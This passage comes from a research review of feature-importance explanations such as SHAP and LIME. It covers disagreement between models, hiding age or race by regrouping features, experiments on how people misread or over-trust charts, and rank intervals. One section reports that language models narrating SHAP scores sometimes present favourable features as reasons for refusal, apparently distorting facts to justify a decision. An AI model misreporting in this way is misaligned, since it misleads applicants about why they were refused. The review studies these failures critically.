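They then computed Shapley values for 1,000 people under every model, using the same random samples each time so that any difference came from the models. Two explanations disagreed if they had different features in the top three or gave one of those features opposite signs. The order within the top three didn't matter. They contradicted each other if a top-five feature in either explanation raised the predicted risk under one model and lowered it under the other. The table gives the average probability of each for a pair of models:

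| Dataset | Top three disagree: most accurate models | Top three disagree: new seed only | Top five contradict: most accurate models | Top five contradict: new seed only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payments | 79.4% | 51.1% | 54.9% | 9.3% |
| Serious delinquency | 59.9% | 35.6% | 29.0% | 10.4% |
| Car insurance claims | 76.6% | 43.4% | 23.6% | 0.6% |

The choice of baseline also affected how much the models disagreed. The figures above use 100 people from the training data as the baseline. When Brunet and colleagues instead compared each person with a single average applicant, disagreement between credit card models with different seeds rose from 51.1% to 72.1%.

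The models agreed much more often about whom to accept. With the threshold set to accept half the applicants, two models made different decisions in 4.35% to 12.7% of cases. A lender can't use disagreement between predictions to find the people with unstable explanations, because on two of the datasets the two kinds of disagreement were almost uncorrelated.

These percentages probably overstate how often a refusal letter would change meaningfully. One replaced feature counts as a disagreement even if the other two stay the same. The lists also include features that lowered the predicted risk, which a letter would leave out. In addition, the credit card data contain closely related features, such as repayment status in successive months. Replacing one month with another changes the list, but it wouldn't change a letter that gave "recent payment record" as the reason.

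The contradictions are harder to dismiss, because they reverse the meaning of a reason. Brunet and colleagues worked out when this can happen in a linear model. If the features are independent, and the analyst accepts any model whose loss is within ε of the best, a feature's coefficient can lie anywhere within

√( ε / (average of x² + α) )

of its best value, where α is the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. Take a feature with an average square of 1, no penalty, and ε = 0.01. The coefficient can then move by 0.1 in either direction, so any feature whose best coefficient is between −0.1 and 0.1 could have either sign. The range is wider for features that vary little and for features that are correlated with others. A feature with a large, well-determined effect is much safer to report.

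Thackshanaramana's later comparison of tree-based models with logistic regression found the same problem on a wider range of data. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) tested whether the reported features are correct, using artificial data with 20 features and a known formula. On a linear task, about 80% of SHAP's top features were among the true top features for the case being explained. On two nonlinear tasks, the share fell to about 50%, compared with 25% to 30% for random choice. The "true" features came from the formula, not the neural network that SHAP was explaining, so some of the errors may be the network's rather than SHAP's. This limits what the test shows about refusal letters, which have to describe the lender's model, including its mistakes.

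### Hiding a feature by regrouping it

A lender can also change the apparent reasons for a decision without changing the model. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a lender that wrongly refuses a loan to Ann, who is 30, and finds that age was the most important feature. The lender replaces exact ages with broad groups and runs SHAP again, and age ranks lower.

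If the model adds one point for each year of age, Ann's age score is her age minus the average. The four applicants in the illustration are aged 30, 40, 50 and 40, with an average of 40, so Ann, who is 30, scores 30 − 40 = −10. If everyone under 50 is put in one group and each group is represented by its median age, Ann and the two 40-year-olds all count as 40, the remaining applicant counts as 50, and the average becomes 42.5. Ann's age score is then 40 − 42.5 = −2.5, a quarter of its former size, because she now has the same recorded age as two of the other three applicants.

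The researchers tested this on American census data, with a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, sorting ages into 12 groups of equal width moved age from first to fifth in the importance ranking, although the model and its prediction stayed the same. Across their experiments, age moved by as many as 20 places. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost zero. They also built a search for age groupings that would hide age's importance while barely affecting the predictions.

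Regrouping doesn't always have such large effects. In the test of LIME described earlier, broad bands hardly changed its rankings. But a lender that wants to hide a feature needs only one grouping that works. An auditor could detect this by checking that the explanation and the model use the same inputs. In the example, the lender's model scored Ann as 30 and the explanation treated her as 40, so the explanation doesn't accurately describe the factor the lender scored. If the lender had used the broad groups in the model from the start, the inputs would match and the auditor would find nothing wrong.

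### Which harms have been documented

An applicant who receives the wrong reason may spend months correcting the wrong thing. Brunet and colleagues describe someone told that their existing lines of credit hurt their application, when a trivially different model would have counted them in the applicant's favour. If the lender replaces its model before the person applies again, advice that was correct can become harmful. This harm is inferred from tests on models, as the researchers didn't follow any refused applicants to see what they changed or whether it helped.

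There is better evidence that people can be unable to contest a decision. CK had to go to court to find out how a company had assessed her, and the court found the company's explanation inadequate. But her problem was a missing explanation, so her case doesn't show that a misranked feature has the same effect. A wrong list of reasons could be worse in one respect, because an applicant who has received four specific reasons may see no need to ask for more.

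The evidence that a ranking can hide unfair use of a feature comes from experiments on census data, and the lender in the story about Ann is imaginary. Still, Hwang and colleagues show that the method works, so a low SHAP score for race or age is weak evidence of fairness. Comparing approval rates between groups also helps, because regrouping a feature in the explanation can't change who got a loan. The effects test gave lenders a legal reason to make that comparison, but Regulation B no longer contains the test.

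## Experiments with people: how scores are misread and what wrong scores do to decisions

Someone who uses a feature importance ranking to make a decision may misread a correct ranking or believe a wrong one. Tests on models alone can't measure either mistake, so researchers have shown importance scores to lay people, doctors and fraud analysts and recorded what they concluded and decided.

### What people infer from a correct chart

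Even specialists can misread these charts. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. They found that few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed, and concluded that data scientists trust such tools too much. Later experiments have tested more people, mostly lay readers, on questions with definite answers.

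In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested whether people notice what an importance chart leaves out. Their 200 British participants, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning, saw predictions of disease risk based on seven measurements, such as glucose, insulin and body mass index. Each person saw four types of explanation, including a global importance chart. The models were simple enough that the researchers could be certain every explanation was correct, so any mistake came from the reader.

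For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. They could judge one from the importance chart, for example that the model used all seven measurements and relied most on glucose. The other said that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk. The right answer to that one was "cannot infer", because the chart showed how important each feature was but not whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

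About 68% of participants correctly judged the statement that could be checked against the importance chart. Xuan and colleagues' regression coefficients imply that only about 20% recognised that the other statement couldn't be checked against it, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random. The people who got this wrong were also more confident than those who got it right. Participants rated the chart as easier to understand than a written explanation of what would have to change to get a different prediction, but the chart was more misleading, since 39% recognised the limits of the written explanation.

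The test was slightly unfair, because most people know that a high body mass index is unhealthy, and participants may have answered from general knowledge. They may also have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. They chose it less than twice on average, although it was the right answer to four of the eight questions. Still, a patient who reads a chart at home also has general knowledge, and may draw a conclusion about the model that the chart doesn't support.

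### Which chart people read best

A chart of local SHAP scores shows whether each feature raised or lowered the prediction. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of drawing such a chart in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. A bar chart gives each feature a bar to the left or right of zero. A waterfall plot joins the bars end to end, from the average prediction to the prediction for the case being explained. A force plot puts all the scores on a single line, with positive scores on one side of the prediction and negative scores on the other.

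All 267 participants in the main experiment had at least a bachelor's degree. Each saw two of the charts, which explained a model's predicted prices for houses in Boston, and answered nine questions about each chart. The questions covered which features mattered most, whether a feature raised or lowered the price, and how the scores combined.

Participants did worst with the force plot. When asked which features mattered, a typical participant had an 87% chance of answering correctly with the bar chart and a 77% chance with the force plot, according to the fitted statistical model. Questions about direction were much harder, with about a 44% chance of a correct answer with either chart. The waterfall plot was no better than the bar chart overall, even though it emphasises how the scores add up. Collaris and colleagues then redrew the waterfall and force plots to make them more intuitive and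 tested 279 more people, but the results improved little. They tentatively recommend bar charts.

None of the drawings fixed the most common mistake, which was to read the direction of a feature's effect from its SHAP score. Two of the questions about direction asked what would happen to the predicted price if a feature increased, and 91% of participants expected it to rise or fall. SHAP scores alone can't show this, because the sign also depends on whether the feature's value is above or below average, as with the customer whose income was below average. A low crime rate can get a positive score even if more crime would lower the predicted price.

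Common sense would stop most readers from concluding that crime raises prices, and Collaris and colleagues suspect that many participants relied on it. They call this a big problem, because people who do so confuse what they expect in the real world with how the model works. The mistake is probably more harmful where readers have no expectations to correct it. Few people know in advance whether the activity of an obscure gene should raise or lower a prediction, so a geneticist may have to rely on the sign of the score alone.

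Across both experiments, participants who reported more knowledge of AI found the charts more informative but scored slightly lower on the questions. This is a reason not to assume that a bank's analysts will read these charts better than its customers.

### When a language model describes the scores

Some systems use a language model to turn the scores into a paragraph. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) reports that participants in one pilot study preferred such paragraphs to SHAP plots. This preference makes the paragraph's accuracy more important, because a reader who sees only the paragraph can't check it against the plot.

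Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues proposed an automatic check. One language model writes a paragraph from a table of the four most important features. Another model reads the paragraph without seeing the scores, and records the rank and direction that the paragraph gives each feature, along with any value it mentions. A program then compares these records with the original table:

rank accuracy = features with the correct stated rank / features mentioned

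Direction accuracy and value accuracy are calculated the same way, except that value accuracy counts only the values the paragraph states. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the paragraph swaps A and B, its rank accuracy is 50%. If it instead moves D to the front, every feature has the wrong rank and the rank accuracy is 0%, although A, B and C are still in the right order relative to one another. A low rank accuracy may therefore exaggerate how misleading the paragraph is.

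The paragraphs also contain claims that are not in the table, because the language model is instructed to suggest why each feature had its effect. A paragraph about a football prediction might say that fouls counted against a team because people dislike aggressive play. If a misleading table shows exercise as bad for health, the language model has to give a reason why exercise is harmful, which makes the error more persuasive.

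The researchers tried to catch false reasons by using a language model to score how unexpected each one was. "Exercise is unhealthy" scored almost three times as high as "Exercise is healthy". But a false reason can sound plausible, so this method has the same weakness as checking whether a ranking makes biological sense.

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) examined the errors several newer language models made when describing SHAP scores for unfavourable decisions. Every model reported at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but the models made more mistakes about the direction and order of the features. The direction errors were far from random. In 86% of them, the model presented a feature that had counted in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

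Directions were least accurate on a German credit dataset, largely because some facts that counted in an applicant's favour sound bad, such as having no checking account or having a "critical" credit history. A refused applicant could read that having no checking account had hurt their application when the model had counted it in their favour. They might then open an account, which could worsen their next score.

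According to the paper, these errors occur either because the language model's expectations override the table or because the model distorts the facts to justify the decision. For example, GPT-4o mini ranked checking-account status first regardless of its SHAP rank. Taking a vote across several runs of the same model would not remove an error like this, because most runs would repeat it. The errors can also affect some groups more than others, because some are more likely to have the feature values that trigger them.

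In 82% of the ordering errors, the paragraph made the milder mistake of naming the correct top three features in the wrong order. This matters little to an applicant who checks all three, but more to one who acts only on the first.

The two most expensive models made the fewest mistakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best on direction and order, and GPT-4.1 was best on values. Stronger models were already available when the paper appeared, so current systems may make fewer errors than these.

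*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) adds a correction step. One component extracts the rank, direction and value of each feature from a draft and lists every mismatch with the SHAP table. Another looks up the correct entries and writes instructions for fixing the draft. This step targets the errors that reverse a reason for refusal. But it doesn't catch errors in the scores themselves, because a paragraph that accurately repeats a wrong table would pass.

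### Wrong explanations in a controlled task

To measure the effect of wrong scores on people, researchers need to know which scores are right. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore created both the data and a simulated AI. Their 200 participants saw line graphs of 200 points. Each graph contained an added peak or valley, 30 points wide, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. The AI put graphs with an added peak in class A and graphs with an added valley in class B.

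A coloured band, designed to look like the output of an attribution method, highlighted the part of the graph that had determined the class. It didn't show whether a peak meant A or B, so participants had to work this out. They made 20 practice predictions, seeing the AI's answer after each, and then 20 test predictions without feedback.

The researchers varied correctness by moving the band sideways, so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true section. Even the largest shift was only 13 or 14 points along the 200-point graph. Each participant saw just one level of correctness. Afterwards, the researchers asked what pattern the AI had used:

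| Correctness | Correct predictions | Participants who named the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would get 50% of the predictions right, so people who saw the two least correct versions learned almost nothing.

The effect of a small error is uncertain. Accuracy was 6.6 percentage points lower when explanations were 85% correct than when they were 100% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher. The researchers had set 10 points, or two extra mistakes in 20 predictions, as the threshold for a meaningful loss. The interval includes both no loss and a loss above that threshold, so this study does not show that an explanation can be 15% wrong without harm.

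Lowering correctness from 85% to 70% reduced accuracy by another 8.1 points, a statistically significant drop. The step from 70% to 55% made little difference, and the researchers could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. Accuracy at 70% correctness was already so close to guessing that it had little room to fall, so this result doesn't mean that people tolerate large errors well.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of their predictions right, while many others stayed near 50%. At the two lowest levels of correctness, nobody got more than 75% right. Wrong explanations therefore reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

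Only 37 of the 200 participants could name the rule. Even among the 23 who predicted well with correct explanations, only 12 did. Some may have recognised the pattern without being able to describe it, since abstract shapes are hard to put into words. Another 23 participants, across all four groups, described only the coloured band and not the graph underneath.

People also had little idea how poorly they understood the AI. At full correctness, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how it worked, compared with 40% at 70% correctness and 37% at 55% correctness. A company that asked users whether an explanation was helpful could easily miss that it was wrong.

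These results may understate the harm of a wrong ranking. When the band moved, it covered random ups and downs, which did not consistently favour either class. A loan officer who wrongly believes that a model relied on income could make the same mistake in every case. But a loan officer knows about loans and might notice an absurd explanation, whereas Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which nobody could.

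### Why a control group matters

Every participant in that experiment saw an explanation, so it can't show whether wrong explanations were worse than none. An older study, *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020), shows how much such a comparison can change the conclusion. In it, 796 people tried to choose the more accurate of two models that predicted Airbnb prices in New York. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles, so the New York model was better. Participants saw a feature importance chart for each model, but one group's charts showed random numbers.

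People with SHAP charts chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 54.8% for people with random charts, a gain of 6.8 percentage points. Comparing the SHAP group with the 50% expected from guessing would have overstated the gain as 11.6 points. Dinu and colleagues suggest that participants with no useful information chose the model with the smaller displayed error. That would have given the right answer in five of ten examples in one version of the data and six of ten in the other, close to the random group's 49.5% and 60.2%.

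People could also do worse with real importance scores than with random ones. In the second version of the data, people who saw the coefficients of a simple linear model were right only 46.7% of the time. The charts described the model correctly but apparently led people away from a rule of thumb that worked better.

### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic decision in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Eight doctors, four of them with three years' experience or less, chose insulin doses for 40 hospital patients, first without help, then with a dose recommended by an AI, and then with both the dose and an explanation. The stages were at least a week apart, and nobody told the doctors that they were seeing the same patients again.

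| Help | Average error in units of insulin | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The error is the difference from a dose chosen by a panel of three specialists. Doctors did significantly better with the suggested dose and explanation than with no help, but the extra improvement from the explanation was not statistically significant. The explanation also always came last, so some of that improvement could be due to practice.

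In ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation with a faulty one by shuffling the contributions among the features. Experts checked that none of the resulting reasons was medically plausible, and the doctors weren't told. The explanations then helped less and in some cases did harm, especially for the less experienced doctors.

The doctors may not have given worse doses, because the measure of benefit combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. The score could have fallen because doctors gave the same doses but felt less sure of them, which would be a sensible response to an absurd explanation and much less worrying than wrong doses. The result is also tentative, because the study had only eight doctors and ten cases.

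The study's "correct" explanations were also adjusted to fit medical knowledge, so they were not simply the ones that best described the AI. Specialists reviewed the explanations, and engineers added rules to change them. For one patient, doctors had halved the lunchtime insulin from 6 to 3 units, and blood sugar after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The original explanation said that this combination lowered the recommended dose. He and colleagues treated this as a mistake, and a new rule changed the effect to an increase.

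The change is right if the explanation is meant to describe good medicine. But if the AI did lower the dose for that reason, the original explanation had exposed a dangerous flaw that the new rule would hide. The experiment therefore tested explanations that agreed or disagreed with medical knowledge, rather than correct and incorrect descriptions of the AI.

### Wrong advice with an explanation attached

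An explanation can also be dangerous if it makes bad advice more convincing. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021). They asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right in eight of those 12 cases and wrong in four.

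Some of the advice came without an explanation. The rest came with an uninformative sentence about diagnosis codes, a list of four features from the patient's history, or some rules of thumb for prescribing. Five experts had rated the drugs, and a clinician scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice.

| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
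|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Uninformative sentence | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.357 without advice, 0.298 with wrong advice and no explanation, and 0.262, the lowest score, with wrong advice and a list of features. The lowest score was significantly below the score without advice, but that difference includes the effect of the wrong advice as well as any effect of the list, so it doesn't show that the list made the advice more persuasive. Of the total drop of 0.095, 0.059 occurred with wrong advice alone, and the list might explain the remaining 0.036.

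That remaining difference could easily be due to chance. If we treat the two sets of scores as independent, the published confidence intervals imply that adding the list had an effect between a drop of about 0.10 and a rise of about 0.03. The list may have done harm, but the study doesn't establish that. It also gives no sign that the list helped clinicians reject wrong advice or make better use of correct advice.

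The experiment also provides little evidence about wrong importance scores. The error was in the recommended drug. The researchers invented the advice, so there was no model for the four features to describe correctly or incorrectly.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations are not enough to prevent overreliance on imperfect algorithms. But the clinicians also relied too little on the advice. Always following it would have given a score of 0.667, while the clinicians averaged 0.356 with its help, almost exactly what they scored without it. Those who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians tended to be more confident but less accurate, much like the participants with more AI knowledge in the study of SHAP charts.

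### More confidence without more accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared showing people real SHAP scores with showing them no explanation. Across 3,735 case reviews, 37 participants saw a model's risk score, usually with an explanation, and decided whether the case was risky. The explanation showed the four features with the largest Shapley values and short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high". Only five participants were professional fraud analysts, so the study is weaker evidence about professionals than its setting suggests.

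None of the eight versions of the Shapley value detectably improved accuracy, but some raised confidence. The table shows four of them as odds ratios, where 1 means no change from seeing no explanation:

| What stands in for an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Values from the data, ignoring the known features (marginal) | 0.76 | 1.11 |
| Values that fit the known features (conditional) | 0.99 | 1.58 |
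| Values that would change the prediction (counterfactual) | 1.02 | 1.55 |
| The average value of each feature | 1.05 | 1.49 |

The study could have missed moderate effects on accuracy. For the marginal version, the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 0.53 to 1.09. If people made the right decision in 80% of cases without an explanation, this interval would correspond to between 68% and 81% with one. The results are good evidence against a large improvement, but they don't rule out a harmful effect.

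The paper's claim that explanations "consistently" increased confidence is too strong. The last three versions in the table clearly increased it, but the marginal version's effect was too small to distinguish from chance. A bank that uses SHAP with marginal values therefore has less reason to worry about overconfidence than the summary suggests.

Automation bias would produce higher confidence without higher accuracy, but this pattern doesn't prove automation bias. The direct test is whether explanations make people accept more of a model's mistakes. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was further from the truth, which suggests that they often followed the score. But this result combines cases with and without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations made participants more likely to follow it.

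The study also compared standard computer-based measures of explanation quality with people's reactions. None of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Developers often assume that explanations are easier to use when they concentrate the importance in a few features, but these explanations were associated with lower confidence. A developer therefore can't assume that the version with the best technical score will also suit the people who use it.

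### The missing trial

The experiments differ in ways that make it hard to combine their results:

| Study | Real model | Wrong explanations | Comparison without an explanation | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baer and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Predict an AI's answer |
| Dinu and colleagues | Yes | Yes, random scores | No | Choose the better model |
| He and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Choose an insulin dose |
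| Jacobs and colleagues | No | No, wrong advice | Yes | Choose an antidepressant |
| Oliveira e Silva and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Judge whether a case is risky |

None of these studies changed only the order of the features. The insulin study came close, but shuffling the contributions also changed the size and direction of each feature's effect. It also produced reasons no doctor should find plausible, whereas a ranking that is wrong because of correlated features or a poor baseline would usually look reasonable. The fraud study used reasonable rankings and kept the display the same, but changing the version of the Shapley value could change which four features appeared as well as their order.

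A trial could test the effect of order alone by keeping the case, the model's advice and the listed features the same, and randomly varying which feature comes first. Credit refusal letters would suit this well because they list reasons without scores. Researchers could reorder only features with nearly equal scores, so that no applicant received a false reason. They could record which problem each applicant tried to fix and whether a later application succeeded. A trial with doctors would need both cases where the model's advice was right and cases where it was wrong, because a misleading order might do harm in only one kind of case.

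Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that people make the right decision in 70% of cases with the correct order and 65% with the wrong one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, the number of independent decisions needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so the real number would be higher. The test of shuffled explanations for insulin doses had eight doctors and ten cases.

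## Putting intervals on one model's ranking

An analyst with one finished model may want to know which parts of its importance ranking are reliable. Even with the model fixed, global scores vary with the test cases, and SHAP and LIME scores usually vary with the random samples too. Statisticians can measure both kinds of variation without retraining the model and use them to give each feature a rank interval, the range of positions it could hold.

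### Why error bars on the scores are not enough

Suppose that three features have these scores:

| Feature | Score | Standard error | 95% error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.34 to 0.46 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.29 to 0.41 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.14 |

The standard error is the typical size of the error in a score. The bars for A and B overlap, and their order is uncertain, but overlap is an unreliable guide. A better check compares the difference between the scores with the standard error of that difference. If the errors in the two scores are independent, that standard error is √(0.03² + 0.03²), or about 0.042. The difference of 0.05 is then 1.18 standard errors, well below the 1.96 that the usual two-sided 5% test requires.

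With four times as much data, the standard errors would halve. If the scores stayed the same, z would rise to 2.36, which is significant. But the error bars would still overlap, running from 0.37 to 0.43 for A and from 0.32 to 0.38 for B.

The errors are often not independent, because the analyst computes both scores from the same cases. If the cases that give A a high score also tend to give B a high score, the errors partly cancel in the difference. In the original example, a correlation of 0.9 between the errors would raise z from 1.18 to 3.73, and a correlation of −0.5 would lower it to 0.96, although the error bars would look the same. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes a similar problem when the outputs of a decision tree are uncertain. One feature's lowest possible score and another's highest may require different tree outputs, so the paper recommends comparing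 the two features under the same outputs.

A feature's rank also depends on all the other scores, so it can be very uncertain despite a narrow error bar if ten other features have nearly the same score, or secure despite a wide one if no other score is close. Readers also can't assume that the largest scores are the most precise. When Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) reran explanations 100 times in *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, they found almost no correlation between a feature's importance and its uncertainty (0.13 on one dataset and 0.01 on another).

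### From case-level scores to rank intervals

In *Confident Feature Ranking*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2024) developed a method that produces intervals for the ranks themselves. They illustrated the need for it with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington. They drew 1,000 samples of 50 cases each and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score in each sample. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples, and the same order with working day and month swapped appeared in 29.1%. Two analysts who each explained this model with their own 50 cases would therefore get different rankings about 43% of the time.

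The method starts with a table that has a row for each case and a column for each feature. For SHAP, each entry is the absolute value of a local score. The analyst then takes four steps:

1. Average each column to get the global scores.
2. For every pair of features, test whether the first scores higher than the second, and whether the second scores higher than the first.
3. Correct the results for the number of tests.
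4. For each feature, count how many others score significantly higher and how many score significantly lower.

The tests in the second step use the difference between the two features' scores in each case:

t = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of cases)

Because each difference comes from a single case, the test automatically allows for correlation between the two features' scores.

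The bicycle model has seven features, which form 21 pairs and require 42 tests. With so many tests, some would probably show a difference by chance. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the features were tied. Neuhof and Benjamini correct the p-values with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest by 42, the next by 41 and so on, and stops at the first result above the chosen limit. With a limit of 10%, the chance of putting even one pair in the wrong order is at most 10%. They also offer Min-P, which resamples the data to estimate how the tests are related. It can be less strict than Holm's procedure but takes longer to compute.

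The counts from the last step give the interval:

best possible rank = 1 + number of features that score significantly higher

worst possible rank = number of features − number that score significantly lower

Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet had proposed intervals of this kind in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions* (2018), with Dutch hospitals as an example. For one sample of 50 cases from the bicycle data, the results were as follows, with 1 as the most important rank:

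| Feature | Average score | Observed rank | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 129.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Year | 44.8 | 2 | 2 |
| Temperature | 33.8 | 3 | 3–4 |
| Working day | 29.0 | 4 | 3–5 |
| Month | 24.0 | 5 | 4–5 |
| Weather | 10.9 | 6 | 6 |
| Day | 5.7 | 7 | 7 |

Hour and year scored significantly higher than working day, while weather and day scored significantly lower, so working day could rank anywhere from third to fifth. The intervals don't show every test result. For instance, the intervals for temperature and month both include fourth place, even though temperature scored significantly higher than month.

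These intervals are simultaneous, so there is at least a 90% chance that all seven contain the true ranks. If each interval had a separate 90% guarantee and the errors were independent, the chance that all seven were right would be 48%. The stronger guarantee matters because readers usually choose which features to discuss after seeing the ranking. With it, an analyst can also be 90% sure of including the true top three by keeping the four features whose intervals reach third place or better: hour, year, temperature and working day.

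In the example with A, B and C, both A and B score far above C, with z values of 8.3 and 6.9. A and B don't differ significantly, so they share ranks 1–2, and C is securely third. With four times as much data, the p-value for A scoring above B would be 0.009. It would be the third smallest of six p-values, so Holm's procedure would multiply it by 4, giving 0.037. This is below 0.05, so A would be securely first and B second.

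Collecting four times as much data wouldn't guarantee this result, because the observed scores would change too. If the true difference were exactly 0.05, the larger sample would separate A and B only about 55% of the time.

### When the intervals are too wide or too narrow

The method usually gives wider intervals than necessary. Neuhof and Benjamini tested it on simulated scores in 486 settings, and all the true ranks fell within their intervals almost 100% of the time, although the target was 90%. A simpler method, which resamples the cases and records the range of ranks each feature takes, sometimes fell short of the target.

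The method can also fail badly when a few cases have extremely large scores. In a simulation with 30 features and a random forest, the intervals from Holm's procedure were all correct in only 8% of trials with 100 cases and 1% with 3,000. Min-P did better but also got worse with more data, falling from 63% to 14%. This is probably because rare cases strongly affect the true averages but many samples contain too few of them, so extra data increases the statistical confidence in differences that are slightly wrong. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend a test that is less sensitive to extreme values. An analyst should therefore check the distribution of the case-level scores before relying on the intervals.

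An interval for permutation importance can also be too narrow if the analyst shuffles each column many times using the same cases and treats each shuffle as a separate observation. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, the variation in the scores depended mainly on the number of cases, and extra shuffles hardly reduced it. An interval based only on shuffles would therefore leave out most of the uncertainty about new cases.

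Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, show how much the choice of what counts as one observation can matter. They ranked 15 language models on questions from 57 subjects, using 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated each subject as one observation, to learn how the models would rank on new subjects, many intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. The average scores were the same in both analyses. A medical researcher faces a similar choice, because intervals calculated by treating each patient as a separate observation may be too narrow for conclusions about new hospitals.

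With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The same paper suggests choosing in advance a margin below which a difference is too small to matter, then testing whether the difference exceeds it. With a margin of 0.02, the z value for A and B in the larger sample would fall from 2.36 to (0.05 − 0.02) / 0.021, or 1.41. There would then be no good evidence that A was more important by a meaningful amount.

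### Testing only the top of the ranking

A geneticist who can study only five of 1,000 genes doesn't need intervals for the other 995. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore test only the top of the ranking. Their methods can verify the order of the top K features, or only that the right K features are at the top, in any order. Both methods build on a test from *Gaussian Rank Verification* (Goldwasser, Fithian and Hooker, 2025).

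The test has to allow for the fact that the analyst chose the leading feature after seeing the scores. Suppose that two features are really tied. One of them will still come first by chance, and an ordinary one-sided test of whether it is ahead would wrongly say yes 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because either feature could have been the one to lead. Goldwasser and colleagues correct this by asking how surprising the lead is, given that the feature came first:

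p = chance of a result at least this extreme if tied / chance of coming first if tied

For two features, the second probability is one half, so the p-value doubles. In the example, the p-value for A leading B rises from 0.12 to 0.24. With four times as much data, the doubled p-value would be 0.018. When the comparison with the runner-up is the hardest to pass, as it is here, this amounts to a two-sided test with a threshold of 1.96.

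The threshold stays the same regardless of the number of features. To declare A the most important, the analyst must show that A beats every other feature. If A isn't the most important, some other feature is at least as important, and A has at most a 5% chance of passing the test against that feature. Adding features only adds tests that A must pass, so it doesn't make a false declaration more likely.

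Testing the leader against only the runner-up isn't safe. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with five quantities, where the one with the highest true value also has by far the largest error. Chance can easily rank it third or lower, while the top two look clearly separated. In one such draw, the p-value against the runner-up was about two in a billion, but the full test gave 0.42. In this example, testing against only the runner-up at the 5% level would declare the wrong winner at least 34.4% of the time.

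The analyst verifies the order by testing the first feature against all the others, then the second against all those below it, and so on until a test fails. The analyst verifies the top-K set by testing each feature in it against each feature outside it. In the three-feature example, the first test fails, so no rank is verified. But A and B both clearly beat C, so they are verified as the top two. This is enough for a geneticist who can study two genes, but not for a lender that must name one main reason.

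### Correlated scores

These tests assume that the errors in the scores are independent. This is true of one way of estimating Shapley values, which draws separate samples for each feature, but not strictly true of KernelSHAP, a common and more efficient method that estimates all the scores from the same samples. Global scores computed from the same cases can be strongly correlated.

Sood (2025), in *Powerful rank verification for multivariate Gaussian data with any covariance structure*, removes this assumption. The analyst pairs each feature in the top K with each feature outside it and calculates z for every pair, allowing for correlation. If the smallest z is above 1.96, the top K set is secure at the 5% level. In the example, a correlation of 0.9 between A and B would make A the secure leader without more data, provided that A's lead over C remained clear. The method assumes the correlations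 are known, but in practice the analyst must estimate them from the data.

### Error rates for SHAP

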